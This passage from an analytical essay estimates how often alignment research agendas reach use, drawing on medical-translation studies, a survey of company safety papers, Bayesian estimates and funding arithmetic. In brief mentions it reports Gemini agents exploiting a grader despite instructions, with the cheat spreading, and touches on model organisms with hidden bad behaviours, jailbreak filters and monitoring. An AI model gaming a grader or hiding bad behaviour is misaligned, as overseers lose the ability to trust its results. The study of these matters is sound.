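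Like TRACES, Comroe and Dripps measured the share of successes that came from basic research. Even if 62 percent had been exactly right, it would be compatible with half of all basic research leading to treatments, or with one project in ten thousand doing so.

### Following promises forward

In 2003, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis published a study that followed research forward from publication. They searched six leading basic-science journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 articles that clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease, then checked what had happened to each promised technology by 2003.

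Ioannidis reports that researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance. Nineteen had at least one trial with a positive result, five were in licensed use, and one was in wide use. Greek and Greek quote a commentary that identifies the big success as ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease.

A fair test of the alignment success story would look much like this study, because the researchers chose articles for what they promised rather than for what became of them. The sample is fairly small, however, and 5 successes among 101 articles would be unsurprising if the true rate of licensed use were anywhere between about 2 and 11 percent.

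*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) starts at a later stage, with 281 treatments that were first tested in animals at least ten years earlier. Half had reached some kind of study in people and 40 percent had reached a randomised trial, but only 5 percent had been approved.

| Definition of success | 101 promising articles | 281 treatments tested in animals |
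|---|---|---|
| Any study in people | – | 50% |
| Randomised trial | 27% | 40% |
| Randomised trial with a positive result | 19% | – |
| Licensed or approved | 5% | 5% |
| Wide use | 1% | – |

The two studies agree on 5 percent partly by luck. Ineichen and colleagues took their treatments from later reviews of how well animal research carries over to people, not from a list fixed in advance. Such reviews would probably miss a treatment that was tried once in mice and then forgotten, which would make the rates too high. On the other hand, reviewers had written a great deal about stroke and cardiac arrest, where almost nothing has worked. Of the 281 treatments, 166 were for circulatory diseases, and only 1 percent of those won approval. Roughly 10 percent of the rest did. The rate was 20 percent for cancer and zero for mental health disorders, but these groups contained only 15 and 16 treatments.

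Credit is also hard to assign in medicine. For 49 treatments, nearly a third of those studied in people, the first animal experiment appeared after the first clinical study. Some of these treatments may have succeeded, but they can't have originated in the animal research. A careless count could still list them as successes for animal research, much as a careless history of RLHF could attribute TAMER to alignment research.

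A much looser definition of success gives much higher rates. In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) checked whether each article added to the PubMed database for 1995 had been cited by a clinical trial or treatment guideline within 20 years. A quarter of the articles had been. The rate was 30 percent for articles entirely about people and 14 percent for those with no human subject matter. The study excluded no articles for failing, but being cited is a weak test of success. Hutchins and colleagues call the citing trials and guidelines "shots on goal", most of which never directly improve anyone's health.

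### Where the count begins

The rate also depends on how far along a project is when researchers start counting. Greek and Greek report that a new drug entering its first trials in people once had a 14 percent chance of reaching the market, and that this had fallen to 8 percent. These rates cover a late stage of industrial research, since a company will have dropped many weaker candidates before paying for a trial. The figures from Ineichen and colleagues fit them fairly well. If half of all treatments are tested in people and 5 percent win approval, about one in ten of those tested in people wins approval.

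Counting from the start of the search lowers the rate. The 101 promising articles came from a search of about 25,000, so the five licensed technologies amount to 5 percent of the promises but only 0.02 percent of the articles. The lower figure may be too low, because nobody tracked the other articles, and some may have led to treatments. Still, someone could easily get an impressive or a dismal rate from the same record by choosing where to start counting.

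Alignment research has the same range of starting points. Someone could count every idea a researcher posts online, every agenda that leads to several papers, or only the agendas that a company staffs and funds. RLHF would be in all three counts, but most ideas that went nowhere would be only in the first.

Evidence from stroke research suggests that judgement at the later stages may not pick out the best candidates. Researchers had tested 1,026 treatments in animals, and those that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not, according to Ioannidis. Christiano's forecast about debate was also badly off, so choosing well among speculative ideas seems hard even for people who know the field.

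### Most of the returns come from a few projects

A low success rate would matter little to a company if the successes were large enough. There is decent evidence that research results are very unequal, though most of it measures influence rather than money.

In the 2003 study, only one of the five licensed technologies came into wide use. Even papers that led to Nobel Prizes in medicine differed widely in how much clinical researchers used them. Hutchins and colleagues counted how often clinical trials and guidelines cited 28 of these papers. The paper on nitric oxide's role in blood vessels had 159 such citations, and the one linking a bacterium to stomach ulcers had 100, together more than half of the total of 491. Half of the papers had four or fewer citations, and the four papers on circadian rhythms had none.

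Hindsight similarly found that undirected research rarely contributed directly to a weapons system, but described its value as "comparatively great" where it did. Its examples include solid-state electronics and nuclear weapons. The figure of 0.3 percent understates the value of undirected science because it is based on a count of events, in which an early step towards the transistor counts the same as a better way of making a casing.

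The Defense Department had also hoped to calculate the value of research per dollar, but its investigators gave up on finding a simple formula. Each weapon combined many advances whose effects depended on one another, and more than 80 percent of the events were used in more than one weapon system. Nobody could say how much of a missile's improvement came from a particular idea. Outsiders face much the same problem when they try to estimate how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from RLHF.

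Unequal returns support the venture capitalist's version of the success story, but they make it a risky plan for a single company. Suppose a project earns real money only if it is widely used, and one project in 101 is. The winner would have to bring in 101 times the average project's cost for the group to break even. A company that backed 20 such projects would have an 82 percent chance of having no winner. A government that funds thousands of projects can rely on the average return, but a company with a few teams may never earn it.

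### What carries over to alignment research

The 5 percent figure comes from laws, costs and biological facts that have no counterpart in software, so it cannot simply be applied to alignment research. In both medical studies, though, the success rate fell each time the definition of success became stricter, and that pattern is more likely to carry over. Of the 19 technologies with a positive trial, only 5 were in licensed use by 2003. The ten laboratory results that Rosenblatt cites are roughly at the stage of a positive trial, or earlier.

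Software research probably gets used at a higher rate than medical research, because a new drug needs years of trials and a regulator's permission, while a developer can often try a training method within weeks and drop it if it doesn't help. Google went from noticing how well linear probes worked to using them in Gemini in about a year. In medicine, the treatments that won approval took a median of ten years from the first animal study, and one took 34.

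Involving a likely user in the research probably helps too. In the 2003 study, technologies were ten times as likely to reach a trial if the original article had an author from industry. Many alignment researchers work for the companies that would use their methods. However, companies in the study may have joined the projects that already looked most useful. If so, adding an industry author to a speculative project would help very little.

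A research agenda also has more chances to produce something useful than any one of the 101 articles had, because the people working on it can publish several papers, change their approach and try again.

The main reason to expect a lower rate is that many alignment agendas address problems that products don't have yet. The 101 articles promised help with diseases that people already had, and patients and doctors were waiting for anything that worked. A method for supervising AI systems far more capable than people has no such customers today. Debate, for instance, might work as its inventors hoped and still go unused for years. Hindsight also supports this expectation, since 61 percent of its events arose from work on a specific system's requirements. But without the failures, we can't tell whether such work succeeded more often or was just more common.

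The age of the methods also makes the comparison harder. Ineichen and colleagues excluded any treatment whose first animal study was less than ten years old, since it might not have had time to succeed. By that standard, debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, all proposed in 2018, would still be too new to count. Ten years is a long time in AI, so a shorter limit makes sense for methods that companies could use now. It makes less sense for methods meant for systems that don't exist yet, because those methods may not have had a chance to be useful.

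Finally, use is weaker evidence of success in software than in medicine. To license a drug, a company has to show that the drug works and is acceptably safe. A developer can build a method into a model because it improves a benchmark or pleases customers, without showing that it reduces the risk its inventors were worried about. Alignment research could therefore have a much higher rate of use than medicine's 5 percent and still succeed less often at its intended purpose.

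## What would a fair base rate be, and what would it mean for funding?

Medical researchers chose the 101 promising articles before checking what came of them. Nobody has yet done this for alignment research. The method would be easy to copy, but the base rate would depend heavily on a few choices. Whoever does the counting should make those choices before seeing any outcomes.

### Rules for a fair count

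A fair count starts from a list of research agendas drawn up before their outcomes were clear. The list could come from a grant register, a company's research plan or a survey of the field. A list compiled from memory years later will include RLHF and leave out most of what other researchers were trying at the time.

The unit should be the agenda, and the rule for what counts as one should be the same for successes and failures. An agenda might need at least two papers, for example, or a year of one researcher's time. Counting whole areas of research instead makes success look far more common. If each agenda has a 10 percent chance of reaching use, and an area contains k unrelated agendas, the chance that at least one of them gets there is

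1 − 0.9ᵏ

If nine in ten alignment research agendas never lead to a product, and their outcomes are independent, an area with five agendas still has a 41 percent chance of at least one success, and an area with twenty has an 88 percent chance.

The payoff needs an equally plain definition. Two people could usually agree on whether a developer had used a method in a released model within five years of the first paper, but they would struggle to agree on whether the research had "proved valuable". The definition should also specify whose payoff it is, since one company may use research that another paid for.

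A fair base rate should allow every agenda the same amount of time to turn into a product, and should count closely linked agendas as one. RLHF and constitutional training would count as one agenda, and so would debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling.

### The best list so far

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, compiled the most useful list of company research. They found 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. This subject is broader than alignment. They checked the companies' websites and searched an online archive for papers with certain terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

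Research on enhancing human feedback made up 39 percent of the papers. This category covers RLHF and constitutional training, but also debate and amplification. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model in terms people can understand, made up 24 percent.

The last three columns of the table are our own assessment of the public evidence as of late 2026, not a finding of Delaney and colleagues. "Unknown" means that we found no public evidence, and a more thorough search might fill some of the gaps. We credit a category with any method that belongs in it, even one that came after the 80 papers.

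| Category | Papers | Use | Profit | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 (39%) | Yes, for RLHF and constitutional training; unknown for debate and amplification | Unknown | Less harmful answers today; unknown for more capable models |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 (24%) | Some, in an audit of Claude and misuse detectors in Gemini | Unknown | Detectors catch some misuse; wider effect unknown |
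| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 (13%) | Yes, in filters against jailbreaks | Unknown | Good results in tests; effect on real misuse unknown |
| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous properties) | 9 (11%) | Yes, in tests before release | Unknown | OpenAI slowed one model after testing it; effect on risk unknown |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (4%) | Some, in Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk | Unknown | Unknown |
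| Honest AI | 3 (4%) | Some, in OpenAI's checks on written reasoning | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees) | 2 (3%) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | Unknown | Unknown | Laboratory results only |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 (1%) | Indirect, in testing Anthropic's audits | Unknown | Unknown |
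| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Some, in monitoring models | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these entries rest on thin evidence. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the probes in Gemini used fairly simple techniques, and a strict reader might not count either as mechanistic interpretability. The entry for honest AI comes from OpenAI's answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety. OpenAI said it now checks how well people can monitor its models' written reasoning. It had discovered that it accidentally graded that reasoning while training some released models, and it corrected the fault.

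Eight of the eleven categories show at least some use, so counting by category would give a success rate of 73 percent. That would repeat the mistake of counting whole areas of research, because papers on debate would share the credit for RLHF just for being in the same category.

Profit is unknown in every row, and the safety column is nearly empty too, partly because researchers rarely look for effects outside the laboratory. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and finds that 94 percent relied on automated measurements, while only 0.8 percent, or about 17 papers, drew on systems in use. The filters against jailbreaks are a typical case. Anthropic reports that experts spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much harm the filters have prevented.

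The seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute were harsher, questioning the field's reliance on interpretability and on monitoring written reasoning because "detection is not prevention". That is a fair reason not to count every working detector as an improvement in safety, though it goes a little too far, since a company can block a request once it has detected the danger.

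### What the list leaves out

In *IAPS*, a LessWrong post sharing the study, Stein-Perlman (2024) called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. In the comments, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the list missed about half of the company's interpretability output from the period. He named three missing papers and two more that would qualify under a broad definition. Adding all five would raise interpretability's share from 24 to 28 percent.

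Two of the three papers were about improving SAEs, the agenda that the team cut back the following year, so the list is missing some of the research that a count of disappointments should include. Delaney replied that neither search had picked up the papers, and that adding them for one company would make the comparison between companies inconsistent. That is a good reason to leave them out when comparing companies, but not when calculating a base rate.

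The list has smaller faults too. Delaney and colleagues had to correct an earlier version because of an error in the search code, and the corrected study still gives the number of interpretability papers as 19 in one place and 17 in another. They also acknowledge that companies leave some work unpublished, and they think this is especially likely for robustness research, which could help attackers.

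A more basic problem is that the list starts in January 2022, the month OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were its new default. Anyone choosing papers from that month onwards already knew that human feedback was useful, and the list excludes the failed language prototype of 2017. It is therefore a much better cohort for unlearning or control, which were young in 2024, than for RLHF.

A longer list wouldn't necessarily be more complete, because a large database can miss famous successes as well as obscure failures. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, gathered 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from five companies, but found that the InstructGPT paper, with about 13,000 citations, seemed to be missing from their data. They had only OpenAI's announcement of the work, without the paper's citations.

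Arb Research's annual review looks like a better starting point because it lists agendas instead of papers and includes some that didn't work out. The 2025 edition was the third, so someone could check what has happened to each agenda in the first. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly capture work that is easy to describe and publish. But they wrote their lists without knowing which agendas would succeed, which makes the lists more useful for estimating a base rate than a polished history.

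### How little two successes settle

If such a count included 20 agendas, and two of them, RLHF and constitutional training, had reached use, the observed rate would be 10 percent. The number 20 is illustrative, since nobody knows how many agendas belong in the count. Even if it were correct, 20 agendas would be too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

A standard way to allow for this is to begin with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before the count. After s successes in n agendas, the average estimate of the rate is

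(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For two successes in 20 agendas, the estimate is 3/22, or about 14 percent. There is a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies between 3 and 30 percent. Merging the two linked cases leaves one success among 19 agendas, which lowers the estimate to 2/21, or about 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 25 percent.

| Illustrative count | Average estimate | 95% interval |
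|---|---|---|
| 2 successes in 20 agendas | 14% | 3% to 30% |
| Linked cases merged, 1 in 19 | 10% | 1% to 25% |
| 20 successes in 200 agendas | 10% | 7% to 15% |

The merged interval for how often speculative research reaches a product runs from almost never to a quarter of the time, and those rates would call for very different budgets. Narrowing the range enough for a finance director to use it would take a count ten times as large, with the same proportion of successes.

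The uniform prior is also generous, because it implies that an average agenda has an even chance of success before anyone looks at the record. A more sceptical person might start from the 5 percent from the medical studies and give it as much weight as 20 observed agendas. Their estimate would be 7.5 percent, or 5 percent with the linked cases merged. With so few agendas, the estimate depends about as much on the starting assumption as on the evidence.

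The number of agendas matters even more. With two successes and a uniform prior, the estimate would be 25 percent if there were 10 agendas in total and 3 percent if there were 100. The intervals account for the small sample but not for missing failures, so even the wide ones are too narrow until someone has a proper list of agendas.

### Unfinished agendas

The illustration also counts the other 18 agendas as failures, though some may only be unfinished. Under a five-year limit, no paper on Delaney and colleagues' list has run out of time yet. The oldest, from January 2022, has until January 2027, and the newest has until July 2029.

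Statisticians who study how long patients survive have the same difficulty, because some patients join a study shortly before it ends. They use each patient's record for as long as it lasts. The method works for agendas too. Of 20 agendas, let one reach use within two years. Nine of the others are only two years old, so nothing more is known about them. The remaining ten are at least five years old, and one of those reaches use between its second and fifth year. The estimated chance of not reaching use within five years is

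19/20 × 9/10 = 0.855

so the five-year success rate is about 14.5 percent. Treating the nine young agendas as failures would give only 10 percent. Dropping them from the count would give 2 out of 11, or 18 percent, which is too high because it throws away the fact that none of the nine succeeded in its first two years.

This calculation assumes that young agendas will do about as well as older ones did at the same age. They may do better, since AI companies now have large products in which to try new methods. ChatGPT came out about five and a half years after the 2017 paper on RLHF, while Google went from a promising test of linear probes to a working system in about a year. Young agendas may also do worse, since the best ideas may have come early, leaving the harder problems for later researchers.

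A fixed deadline would be unfair to some agendas, because the systems they are meant for don't exist yet. But their supporters shouldn't be able to call them unfinished forever. They could say in advance what would count as a fair trial. For debate, that could be a test nobody has run yet, using trained, up-to-date models. If a method failed its trial, the count could record a failure without waiting another decade.

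Researchers sometimes abandon an agenda before any such trial. Delaney and colleagues mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, moved away from agent foundations, an attempt to define concepts such as agency mathematically. The institute had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. The agenda belongs in the count as one that stopped without reaching use, although the institute was judging how much time was left and nobody had shown that the mathematics was wrong.

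### Does a low rate defeat the business case?

If one project in twenty succeeds, the success has to bring in more than twenty times the cost of an average project for the company to come out ahead. More generally, research pays for the company that funds it if

p × a × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the total value of a success, a is the share of that value that reaches the company, and C is the average cost of a project. If p is 5 percent and the company keeps everything, V has to exceed 20C. If customers and rivals get three-quarters of the value, it has to exceed 80C.

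The longer a company waits for a success, the more that success has to return. A company that expects 10 percent a year on its money and waits five and a half years, as OpenAI did between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT, needs a success to return about 34 times the average cost of a project instead of 20. The uncertainty about p has a larger effect. Over the interval from 1 to 25 percent, the required return falls from about 80 times the cost of a project to 4 times, before any allowance for waiting.

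The largest AI companies might be able to earn even a high multiple on a successful project. A project that employs ten people for five years at $1 million per person per year would cost $50 million, so twenty would cost $1 billion. Anthropic reported a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. If one successful method raised cash flow at that level by 5 percent, it would bring in nearly $400 million a year. That would pay for all twenty projects in under three years, so a success rate of one in twenty doesn't by itself rule out a business case.

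The harder problem is that published methods also benefit rivals. If a competitor would have published the same method a year later, the company's own research gained it only one year of the improvement, or about $400 million in this example. That doesn't cover the $1 billion, even if the method is worth many billions to the industry. If Christiano is right that others would soon have developed RLHF, its commercial value is a weaker argument for funding such research, because a company gains less by paying to make a discovery first when others would soon have made it anyway.

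A company can keep more of the value of its research by not publishing it. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that major companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. Secrecy is bad for safety, though, because when one company keeps a method for reducing a serious risk to itself, other companies can't use it. Companies also learn from one another's papers, so they would all lose if everyone stopped publishing.

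Research can earn money without reaching a product. Delaney and colleagues point out that impressive interpretability work can help a company hire technical staff, and that a good reputation for safety may attract customers. If governments require companies to explain what their models are doing, a company that already understands its models will also have an advantage. These benefits are real but hard to measure, and an advocate could use them to defend almost any project.

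Managers can also improve the odds by stopping weak projects early. If a company with twenty projects drops fifteen of them after spending a fifth of each one's budget, the total cost falls from twenty full budgets to eight, and a single success has to return only eight times the cost of a full project. But the company might drop a project that would have succeeded later. In 2017 the language version of RLHF looked too unpromising to scale up, and a manager with a strict rule might have ended it.

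Even an accurate base rate would be an average over past agendas, while a company has to decide whether to fund the next one. That agenda may be worse than average if researchers have already pursued the most promising ideas. It may also be much better, for example if it addresses a fault that customers complain about, though it would then no longer be speculative.

### Which research would companies neglect?

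Governments and philanthropists also value the benefits research brings to other companies, so the same success rate can justify a grant that no single company would make. These funders get the most for their money by supporting research that companies won't do themselves. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues tried to predict which research that would be, based on what companies had published and what they had to gain in reputation, regulation and usefulness.

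They thought companies would probably keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and expected somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. Some of these predictions can already be roughly checked against the companies' output in 2025 and 2026. The best public record is the blog of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, but it covers only one company and mixes papers with informal notes.

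The forecast about model organisms was wrong for Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to avoid the subject because it brought no immediate benefit and might alarm the public, though they noted that Anthropic pioneered the approach and might continue with it. The blog describes several model organism projects, including a set of 56 language models with hidden bad behaviours that researchers can use to test auditing methods. Delaney and colleagues seem to have missed that a company that audits its models before release needs some deliberately bad ones to find out whether the audits work.

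Multi-agent safety has received a little more attention than expected, though the two studies described here are only a small increase from zero on the 2024 list. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study in which Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About 14 percent of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and a quarter reported the cheating.

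The prediction about safety by design has held up so far. Nothing on Anthropic's blog proposes replacing today's neural networks with a fundamentally safer kind of AI. The expected growth also happened, at least at Anthropic, which has published work on control, detecting lies, sabotage by AI agents, and confining dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that developers can switch off.

A funder who followed the forecast in 2024 would have correctly expected companies to leave safety by design to others, but would have duplicated some of Anthropic's work on model organisms. A topic isn't a good investment just because companies neglect it, as Delaney and colleagues noted. The British government's research agency ARIA has put £59 million into AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Companies may be avoiding this work because it would take too long to become profitable or because they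 doubt it will succeed, and a funder needs to know which.

### Old methods in the hands of automated researchers

Some research is useful because later researchers can build on it, and counting products leaves out this benefit. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. For each behaviour, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

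Most of what the agents proposed was not new. Ninety-eight percent of their methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. Ninety-five percent of their methods for reducing power-seeking used preference optimisation, mostly a version that learns directly from comparisons between answers, without RLHF's separate reward model. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature survey from the sycophancy experiment, the agents achieved 21 percent of the possible improvement instead of 29 percent. They ran each condition once, so the difference is only suggestive.

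The agents relied on published methods but may not have needed them. In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel enough, and the agents scored at least as well on the benchmarks they were trying to improve. On a separate test, the novel method was much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy. The agents also tended to choose whatever dominated the literature, so an obscure agenda may gain little from being available to them.

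Still, the old papers were evidently useful, though a count of released products would not reflect that. The work came closest to a product in a test where Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This achieved 65 percent of the possible improvement on a broad test of alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Anthropic called the results early signs that such training could become practical, but did not say that it had used any of it in a released model. Under the definitions in a fair count, this does not yet qualify as use or profit.

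Automated research could also change what a low success rate means for funding. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents running for the full 48 hours cost at most about $960, plus the computing for their experiments. At that price, a company could afford to retry many published ideas that it would never assign to a human team, and an agenda shelved years ago might still reach a product. However, the agents need a benchmark to measure their progress. Chen and colleagues chose problems that researchers already knew how to measure and left out harder ones such as scalable oversight, so cheap retries will probably help least with the most speculative agendas.
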